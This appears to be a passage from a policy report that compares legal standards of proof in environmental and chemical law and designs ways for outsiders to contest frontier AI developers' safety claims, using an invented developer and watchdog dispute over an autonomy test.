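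### Suits over dangerous waste

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main US law on waste, lets people sue over a danger even if nobody has broken a rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Citizen suits* section, the defendant must have contributed to the handling, storage or disposal of waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. The plaintiff must prove this on the balance of probabilities, but because of the word "may", the plaintiff only has to prove a threat, not an injury.

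The notice period is usually 90 days instead of 60, and the plaintiff cannot sue if the government is already addressing the danger in one of several listed ways. A judge can order the company to stop what it is doing or take any other necessary action, such as cleaning up the waste.

The danger must still exist when the plaintiff sues, although the harm may come later. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western, Inc.* (1996), a restaurant company had removed oil-contaminated soil from its land in Los Angeles and sued the former owners for the cost. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company because the waste no longer threatened anyone and the act does not let private parties recover past clean-up costs.

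A case from Maine shows how little certainty a plaintiff may need. In 2000 two environmental groups sued Mallinckrodt, a chemical company whose former plant had released mercury into the Penobscot River. The company argued that the groups had not proved the mercury was causing serious harm. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that they needed to show only a reasonable prospect of a serious, near-term threat.

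In 2002, the trial judge made Mallinckrodt pay for an independent scientific study of the river before deciding on a clean-up, because nobody knew whether one would work. The study led to a second trial, and in 2022 a judge approved a settlement committing the company to pay at least $187 million. Ordering the study let the court act on incomplete evidence without guessing at the final remedy, but the whole case took 22 years.

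### Internal review in the EU

In 2021, after its dispute with the Compliance Committee, the EU widened the procedure for asking its institutions for internal review. An environmental group normally has eight weeks to make a request, and the institution should reply within 16 weeks. If the group gets the EU's General Court to annul the reply, the original decision still stands. The institution must consider the request again and may reach the same conclusion.

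TestBioTech, a German organisation critical of genetic engineering, brought the leading case. In 2012 the European Commission authorised food and animal feed made from a Monsanto soybean genetically modified to produce an insecticide and survive the weedkiller glyphosate. TestBioTech and two other groups asked the Commission to reconsider, arguing that the EU's food safety authority had not properly examined allergies or the combined effects of substances in the plant. The Commission rejected their request. The General Court upheld the rejection in 2016, and the Court of Justice did the same in 2019.

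The courts held that the groups had to present facts or legal arguments substantial enough to raise serious doubts about the Commission's assessment, but did not have to prove that the soybean was unsafe. A sound study that contradicted the assessment might be enough, but merely pointing out that someone could have done another test probably would not. The groups also could not rely in court on grounds or evidence they had left out of their original request.

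This bar is higher than it sounds because, on complex technical questions, EU judges look mainly for a manifest error, one so serious that the institution's conclusion is no longer plausible. Unlike Chen, they do not repeat the scientific assessment, so a group can raise a reasonable scientific disagreement and still lose.

In 2021 the European Commission renewed its approval of the insecticide cypermethrin, although the EU's food safety authority had found high risks to insects and aquatic life. The renewal was on the condition that EU countries take precautions to limit exposure. PAN Europe, a network that campaigns against pesticides, disputed whether this made the risk acceptable. The General Court sided with the Commission in February 2024, and PAN Europe then appealed.

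Groups have done better when the Commission skipped a legal step. In 2018 TestBioTech won a case about three other soybeans because the Commission had wrongly refused to consider objections about human health, treating them as outside environmental law. In November 2025 PAN Europe won a case about the weedkiller flumioxazin. The Commission had repeatedly extended the weedkiller's approval while a safety review was unfinished, without properly examining who was responsible for the delay.

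### Proposition 65's reversed burden

Under California's Proposition 65, a business has to prove that a risk is small. The public or private enforcer must first show that the business knowingly exposed people to a listed chemical without a warning. To avoid liability, the business must then prove that the exposure poses "no significant risk" of cancer. If the chemical can harm reproduction, the business must prove that even 1,000 times the exposure would have no observable effect.

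Under California regulations, an exposure poses "no significant risk" of cancer if it causes no more than one extra case among 100,000 people exposed daily over a 70-year lifetime. If all 39 million Californians had that exposure, the limit would allow 390 extra cases over a lifetime, or between five and six a year.

Scientists convert the limit into a dose by estimating how potent the chemical is, often from experiments on animals given large amounts. Suppose a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight corresponds to a risk factor of 0.7, and risk rises in proportion to the dose. The daily limit for a 70-kilogram person is then (0.00001 × 70) / 0.7 = 0.001 milligrams, or one microgram. A food company whose customers consume half a microgram a day would not have to warn them.

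The state has published limits for many chemicals, so a business can often win by measuring its product. In a 2015 case about lead in baby food and fruit juice, manufacturers met their burden by averaging people's exposure over several days. The burden of proof matters much more when there is no clear limit or good evidence.

Companies bore that burden in a long dispute over coffee. A nonprofit sued Starbucks and dozens of other companies in 2010 because roasting coffee beans produces acrylamide, a listed chemical. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge found that the companies had not justified a higher limit for coffee, although the nonprofit had not proved that coffee causes cancer. The state exempted coffee the next year, after reviewing the science, and the companies eventually won. Placing the burden on companies can therefore lead to warnings about products that are probably harmless. The federal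 ruling against acrylamide warnings on food has since reduced that danger.

### How the standards of proof compare

| Procedure | Who must prove what | What a successful challenger gets |
|---|---|---|
| Section 21 petition | The challenger must prove that the risk is unreasonable | An order that the EPA start making a rule |
| Waste suit | The challenger must prove that the waste may be seriously dangerous | An order that the company investigate, stop or clean up |
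| EU internal review | The challenger must raise serious doubts about the assessment | A fresh look by the same institution |
| Proposition 65 | The challenger must prove exposure, then the business must prove that the risk is insignificant | A warning, a court order or a penalty |

The procedures that require the least proof from challengers tend to offer weaker remedies. A court can act on serious doubts when the only consequence is that the decision must be reconsidered, and California can make businesses prove safety partly because they can comply by printing a warning. The waste law is the main exception, since a reasonable prospect of harm can lead to an expensive clean-up.

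### Could they decide a claim about an AI model?

None of these laws covers a developer's claim that its model does not materially help a novice build a weapon. If a legislature applied their standards to AI, they would give very different results. The claim would first have to be made measurable. The hypothetical developer Larkfield, for example, sets its threshold at a doubling of novices' success rate. Its results were 3 successes out of 12 with the model and 2 out of 12 without it. If all effect sizes were considered equally likely beforehand, these results imply roughly a 36% chance that the model at least doubles the success rate.

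Under the section 21 standard, a challenger who had to prove that the model crossed the threshold would lose, because 36% is less than half. The challenger might win if the law also required a safety margin, because the measured increase of 50% is uncomfortably close to 100%. Chen could take his margin from the EPA's established practice, but AI developers and regulators have no comparable convention, so a judge would have to invent one.

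The easier test for petitions that seek more evidence fits Larkfield much better. Larkfield's trial is too small for a reasoned evaluation, and a 36% chance of crossing the threshold supports the argument that the model may present an unreasonable risk. The challenger could get an order for a larger trial without proving that the model was dangerous.

Under the waste standard, a 36% chance might count as a reasonable prospect of serious harm, and a judge could make Larkfield pay for an independent study. The company would reply that its model, unlike mercury in a river, becomes a hazard only if somebody decides to commit a crime. Because the standard also requires a present danger, Larkfield could end the case by withdrawing the model, unless it had already let people download it.

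Larkfield's small trial would probably raise serious doubts under the EU standard, and so would a review like the one Barrett and colleagues did for Google DeepMind's safety case. But judges who looked only for a manifest error might still accept the company's reading of ambiguous tests. Even if the challenger won, Larkfield could reach the same conclusion again and give better reasons.

A Proposition 65 standard would make Larkfield prove its claim. If Larkfield only had to show that the claim was more likely true than false, a probability of 64% would be enough to win. If it had to be 95% confident that the model did not double the success rate, it would need about 370 people in each group, assuming the success rates stayed the same. The reversed burden would matter most if Larkfield had run no trial. Larkfield would then lose, whereas under section 21 a challenger who wanted the model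 restricted would lose for lack of evidence.

Even a perfect trial would measure only part of the danger. Chen had measurements of fluoride in pregnant women's urine, but nobody can measure how many users want to build a weapon or how many of them would succeed outside the laboratory. So a court could decide whether Larkfield's tests support its claim about novices and still be unable to estimate the chance of an attack.

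Proposition 65's limit would also be a poor guide to rare catastrophes, because it concerns the risk to each person. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 Americans. That is 10 expected deaths a year, or 700 over 70 years. In a population of 340 million, each person's lifetime risk would be about 1 in 490,000, well within the limit of 1 in 100,000. A court that applied the limit would have to accept the model, even if the public would not tolerate that chance of losing 100,000 people at once.

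## How could a mechanism for contesting AI risk claims be designed?

Lawmakers could let outsiders contest AI risk claims in at least five ways: a petition that requires a reasoned answer, an expert alert, a lawsuit when a developer breaks its safety framework, a standing review panel, or a complaint that triggers an audit. All except the lawsuit could produce an answer before the developer replaces the model, but an outsider can sue even if the regulator does not want to act. The EU already has a weak version of the expert alert. No current US bill appears to offer outsiders any of the five, although two proposals contain parts that lawmakers could adapt.

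### What current US proposals offer outsiders

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed private verifier to report on their safeguards at least every six months. The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

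The bill would give outsiders little role. Anyone could report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's, as under California's SB 53. Only federal and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the developers' duties. They could also request a review of excessive redactions in a published assessment, but researchers could not. The bill would displace much of SB 53 by barring states from imposing their own rules on AI transparency, audits and incident reports.

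Two less obvious provisions might help outsiders. The Under Secretary would have to make regulations under the ordinary federal procedure, which lets the public comment on drafts and petition for changes. A watchdog could therefore ask for stricter requirements for every framework, but not for the reassessment of a single model. A licensed verifier would also have to report within seven days if it concluded from "new information" that an earlier favourable assessment was no longer valid. An outsider could supply that information, though the verifier would not have to reply.

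The bill's future is uncertain. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July with support from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported a month later that a Democratic representative wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January.

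In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a stricter system in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Government examiners would test models and inspect developers' practices against minimum federal standards. An incident report, a whistleblower or a marked difference between two assessments could prompt an extra "for-cause" examination. ARI does not list complaints from outside groups among the possible causes. Independent researchers would influence the system mainly through their published work, which the regulator would consider when updating its standards.

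ARI also wants developers to halt development or deployment while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute, but does not say who can start such a dispute. If outsiders could, they would have a more powerful remedy than most courts would give them.

OpenAI published its own federal blueprint in June. Khan (2026) examined it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She found that the blueprint named nobody to settle disputes over redactions and left open who would have standing to hold a developer liable.

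### An invented dispute over autonomy

Suppose a developer called Larkfield builds a model for writing software. Under its framework, a model crosses the autonomy threshold if it completes at least half of 50 test projects without human help. Each project would take a skilled engineer a week. A model that crosses the threshold must have constant monitoring in place before release. Larkfield reports that its model completed 18 projects, or 36%, and releases it without the monitoring.

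Millbrook, an invented watchdog with three staff, finds a two-hour limit on each attempt in a footnote to the safety report. Under the framework, each attempt was supposed to run until the model stopped making progress. Millbrook gives the public version of the model 20 similar projects, and the model completes 12. Larkfield replies that those projects were easier.

Only Larkfield's logs can settle the matter. They show that the model was still making progress in 10 of its 32 failed attempts when time ran out. If at least seven of those had succeeded, the score would have reached 25 and the model would have crossed the threshold. This example assumes that eight would succeed if Larkfield reran those ten attempts without the time limit, which would raise the score to 26, or 52%. It also assumes that Larkfield will replace the model in 11 weeks, the time between OpenAI's September announcement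 about Astra and its release of GPT-6.2.

### A petition that requires a reasoned answer

Millbrook could petition Larkfield or a regulator to repeat the test without the time limit. The law would give the recipient a deadline, say 30 days, to agree or publish reasons for refusing. The EPA gets 90 days to answer a petition about a chemical, but Larkfield would have replaced its model by then.

Larkfield could answer quickly because it has the logs, but it would be judging its own work. It might reply that two hours was enough for most of the projects. That would be true of 40 of the 50 attempts, but the result depends on the other ten. The law should therefore require any answer to address the specific evidence, here by stating how many attempts the time limit cut short. A regulator would be more impartial but would need the power to demand the logs.

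Millbrook cannot see the logs, so it should not have to prove that the model crossed the threshold. The easier standard for chemical petitions that request more evidence would suit Millbrook better. Under that standard, it would only have to show that the existing information was insufficient and that the model might be above the threshold.

A petition to the regulator is probably the cheapest design. If an expert's time costs $15,000 a month, two weeks of work on the petition would cost Millbrook $7,500. The regulator could limit its own costs by giving one answer to all petitions about the same test. But if it refused a petition, a poor answer would end the matter unless a judge had the power to check whether the answer dealt with the evidence. No current AI bill appears to include such a petition.

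### An expert alert that triggers an inquiry

Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but it does not have to consider outsiders' evidence, and the office does not have to act. A stronger mechanism would require both to respond. Millbrook would send the panel its test results and the footnote, and the panel would have two weeks to decide whether there were reasonable grounds for suspicion. If it issued an alert, the office would have to complete an inquiry within six weeks or explain publicly why it would not start one.

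The regulator could then demand the logs, find the ten unfinished attempts and order Larkfield to repeat them. If the model crossed the threshold, the regulator could restrict its use until Larkfield added the monitoring. The whole process would take eight weeks.

Experts can recognise a technically weak complaint faster than most officials, which would save the regulator and the developer wasted work. However, Millbrook would have to persuade the experts and then the regulator. A regulator that wanted to protect a politically important company could publish a weak justification and do nothing, unless a court could review its refusal to act.

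No US bill appears to give outsiders this route, but the FRONTIER Act includes a narrower alert. A licensed verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. But the developer would have hired that verifier, and a missing monitoring system might not count as such a risk. The bill's expert panels would only advise on verifiers' licences.

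### A citizen suit over a published framework

In this design, Millbrook could sue only if Larkfield had broken a promise in its published framework. Millbrook would not have to show that the model was dangerous or that the threshold was too high. Much of the proof would come from Larkfield's own report, as it does from company reports in many Clean Water Act cases. Larkfield promised to let every attempt run until progress stopped, but the footnote shows that it imposed a limit.

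Millbrook would first send a notice of intent, which would give Larkfield 60 days to fix the problem. Larkfield could repeat the ten projects, correct the score and add the monitoring, in which case Millbrook would have succeeded without a lawsuit. If Larkfield refused, Millbrook could sue and demand the logs. The judge could order a new test, impose a penalty payable to the government and make Larkfield pay Millbrook's legal costs.

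In federal court, Millbrook would also have to show a concrete injury, which could be difficult for a watchdog that simply distrusts a test. A state court might count the staff time Millbrook had diverted from other work as an injury.

This design appears to have no sponsor in Congress. Some proposals would let private parties sue AI developers, but over harm, not broken promises. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, published a model bill in July that would allow class actions and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning liable even if they were careful. Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal, as CFO Dive described it, would let private parties sue over harm from defective or unreasonably dangerous AI products. Millbrook could not use either proposal, because Larkfield's model has not hurt anyone.

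### A standing review panel with confidential access

A permanent panel could decide the technical question itself. Its members would include specialists in AI testing, statistics and safety engineering, who would be barred from working for the developers they reviewed. Three members would hear each case, examine the confidential evidence and publish as much of their reasoning as they safely could. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors let a company correct factual errors without letting it influence their conclusions. The panel could let both sides correct factual errors on the same terms.

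The panel would find the ten unfinished attempts and watch Larkfield repeat them. After eight succeeded, the panel would rule that the model had crossed the threshold, and Larkfield would have to correct its determination and add the monitoring. The two sides would share the burden of proof. Millbrook would have to raise a serious doubt, and Larkfield would then have to show that its evidence supported its conclusion. If Larkfield withheld the logs, the panel could rule against it.

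Three people would need about six weeks and about $60,000 to do as much work as went into the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. Larkfield's dispute is narrower and might take less time if the panel had no backlog.

The panel would also need secure funding. The governments that the Aarhus Compliance Committee reviews control its budget, and the committee has lost most of its staff support. A fixed levy on large developers would be safer than voluntary contributions, as long as the companies could not reduce it after losing a case.

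No current US proposal appears to include such a panel. ARI would have the government make the final decision on whether a developer had met its obligations. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent than a new industry of private assessors. The small number of developers also suggests that a small panel could handle the work, at least if it could reject weak complaints quickly.

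### A complaint that triggers a for-cause audit

This design would require the fewest changes to current proposals, because they already provide for the audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of one of the largest developers at any time, for example to check earlier findings. ARI's for-cause examinations would serve the same purpose. Lawmakers would need to add that a credible complaint from an outsider is grounds for an audit, and that the regulator must order one or explain its refusal within, say, ten days.

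Millbrook's footnote would probably be credible enough. The auditor would check whether the time limit had affected the result and have Larkfield repeat the ten projects. Auditing a single test should be much quicker and cheaper than auditing a whole company, but the audit could still finish after Larkfield had replaced the model.

It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. The FRONTIER Act would have developers hire their own verifiers, so the firm that approved Larkfield's original test might check it again. ARI would route developers' payments through a fund run by the regulator and limit how much of an auditor's revenue could come from one company. If enough qualified auditors eventually existed, the government would assign one of the two auditors for each type of risk.

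The FRONTIER Act would leave later regulations to specify when a developer must take corrective action after an audit. Without such a rule, Larkfield could receive a critical audit report and keep selling the model.

### How the five designs compare

The table applies each design to Millbrook's dispute. The times and costs are illustrative, and the cost of a lawsuit is the Environmental Law Institute's 1984 average for an environmental case, adjusted for inflation.

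| | Petition | Expert alert | Citizen suit | Review panel | For-cause audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | Anyone | Anyone can send evidence, but only the experts can issue an alert | Anyone with standing | Anyone who raises a serious doubt | Anyone with a credible complaint |
| Evidence available | Public documents, plus what the answer reveals | The regulator can demand logs | Public documents, then logs through the court | Logs, from the start of the review | Logs, seen by the auditor |
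| What the outsider must show | The information is insufficient and the model may be above the threshold | Reasonable grounds for suspicion | The developer probably broke its framework | A serious doubt, which the developer must then answer | A specific, credible concern |
| Time to an answer | About 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 60 days' notice, then probably a year or more | About 6 weeks | About 6 to 14 weeks |
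| Before the next model, in 11 weeks? | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer gives in after the notice | Yes | Perhaps |
| Cost to the outsider | $7,500 | $7,500 | About $125,000, some of it recoverable | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Strongest remedy | A new test or a corrected claim | Restrictions on the model | A court order and a penalty | A binding correction, with the safeguards it requires | Corrective action, if the law requires it |
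| Current sponsor | None | None in the US; the EU has a weaker version | None | None | None for the complaint; FRONTIER Act and ARI include the audit |

A law could combine several of these designs. Millbrook might complain to the regulator first, go to the panel if the regulator refused an audit, and gain the right to sue only if Larkfield ignored the panel or the regulator missed its deadline. Most disputes would then end before reaching court, but Larkfield and the regulator would both know that ignoring Millbrook could lead to a lawsuit.

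### Models change faster than courts

In the NAACP's case over xAI's turbines, 259 days passed between the notice of intent to sue and a ruling that only let the case continue. If Millbrook's suit took as long and Larkfield released a model every 11 weeks, the company would have replaced the disputed model three times before a similar ruling.

The mismatch is even greater for smaller changes. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their models' weights almost weekly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A challenger could therefore win a ruling about a version that nobody uses any more.

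A ruling about a company's methods can stay useful for longer. If a judge decides that the two-hour limit breaks Larkfield's framework, Larkfield cannot use the same limit on its next model. Ball similarly favours regulating AI companies over individual models, partly because models are so temporary. But Larkfield could respond to the ruling by removing the promise from its framework. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer make a significant change to its framework if it published a justification within 30 days and still met the minimum federal requirements.

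Developers could also make their claims easier to challenge. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. If Larkfield had to disclose its assumption that no attempt ended early, Millbrook could challenge the determination by disproving that assumption.

Lawmakers must also decide what happens to the model during a dispute. Halting deployment would prevent Larkfield from profiting from delay, but it would also let anyone obstruct a competitor. If every complaint halted deployment for 30 days and each model drew one complaint, Larkfield's newest model would be unavailable 39% of the time (30 of every 77 days). A fairer rule would require a halt only after the panel found that the complaint was probably right and the danger severe. In less serious disputes, Larkfield could keep selling the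 model but would have to mark its determination as disputed.

The consequence of missing a deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release a model if government evaluators did not finish testing it in time. Khan objects that this would make the protection weakest when the evaluators were busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Another option comes from chemical law, which lets a petitioner go to court when the EPA misses its deadline.

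Congress has considered short deadlines for developers' complaints. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that objected to an emergency order would get a hearing and a decision within 30 days. If the developer challenged a final order in court, the judge would have to set a schedule within ten days. Complaints from outsiders could have similar deadlines, although a regulator would receive many more of them than appeals against emergency orders.

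### The case against private lawsuits

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, Goldberg and Hansen argue against a private right of action for AI rules. They wrote the paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, and both work for Shook Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies. They accept that people who have suffered harm should be able to sue under existing law, but they object to lawsuits that enforce a rule when nobody has suffered harm, as in Millbrook's case.

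Goldberg and Hansen argue first that private lawyers choose cases for profit. Their main example is an Illinois law that lets people sue companies over the misuse of fingerprints and other biometric data. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that plaintiffs did not have to show actual harm, and the number of cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. They cite a study that found average payouts of $506 for plaintiffs and $11.5 million for lawyers. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it appears to set one person's payment against the fees for a whole case, but lawyers do have a financial incentive to bring these cases.

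Capped remedies would remove much of that incentive. The restaurant chain White Castle faced potential liability of $17 billion because Illinois law allowed $1,000 for each violation and the company had repeatedly scanned the fingerprints of 9,500 employees. In 2024 Illinois limited each person to a single recovery for repeated scans. At $1,000 per employee, the same claim would be worth $9.5 million.

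A framework suit could go further and exclude damages. Millbrook could seek only a court order, a penalty payable to the government and reasonable legal fees. But fees alone can attract weak cases, as they have under California's Proposition 65, so a judge would have to approve any settlement. Public funding for complaints that passed an independent screening would make challengers less dependent on fees, although whoever ran the fund could deny money to critics it disliked.

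Weaker incentives would also mean fewer lawsuits. That is a serious problem in water pollution, where citizens already sue very few polluters. It matters less for frontier AI, because even one well-chosen case a year could affect a large share of the industry.

Another objection is the cost to smaller firms. Goldberg and Hansen argue that many defendants settle because they cannot afford years of litigation, even if they have done nothing wrong. They cite one person who filed more than 600 suits against hotels over information on their websites. They also cite Vermont, where the governor vetoed a limited right to sue over data privacy, partly because of fear among small businesses.

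Limiting citizen suits to the frameworks that the FRONTIER Act requires would answer this objection for frontier AI. The Act requires them only from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a restaurant or start-up that used Larkfield's model could not be a defendant.

Goldberg and Hansen also warn that courts interpret the same kind of law differently. They point out that two federal appeals courts treat a single unwanted call or text as sufficient injury, even though the Supreme Court insists on concrete harm. An AI company could face similar uncertainty about what it had to do in each state.

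Lawmakers could reduce this risk by sending every framework suit to one court, as the FRONTIER Act does with challenges to emergency orders. They could also have the review panel decide technical questions before the judge rules. Neither step would make the law fully predictable, because a decision about Larkfield's wording would be little help in interpreting a competitor's different promise.

The paper's preferred alternative is enforcement by public officials, who can investigate before they sue and give a company a chance to correct its mistake. Goldberg and Hansen report that companies came into compliance in 75% of the cases where California's attorney general sent notices under the state's privacy law. A 60-day notice period would give Larkfield the same chance to correct a mistake, but Millbrook would still lack the attorney general's power to demand documents before suing. That is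 a good reason to require a complaint to the regulator or panel before a lawsuit. A diligent prosecution bar, as in environmental law, would prevent duplicate cases.

Developers may also respond to the threat of lawsuits by promising less. Larkfield now promises to let each attempt run until progress stops, but it could promise only "appropriate" time instead. Millbrook would then have almost nothing to enforce, and the public would know less about how Larkfield tests its models. Stelling and colleagues found that developers already use such wording for many important steps, which makes this a strong objection to allowing citizen suits while companies can write their frameworks as they like.

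The best answer is to set minimum contents for frameworks before letting outsiders sue over them. ARI would require developers to define thresholds by a model's behaviour or test results, and would not let later standards reduce the margin of safety. It would also protect developers that in good faith found and corrected errors in their reports on automated research. A similar rule for frameworks would let Larkfield admit that its time limit was a mistake and repeat the ten projects without penalty.
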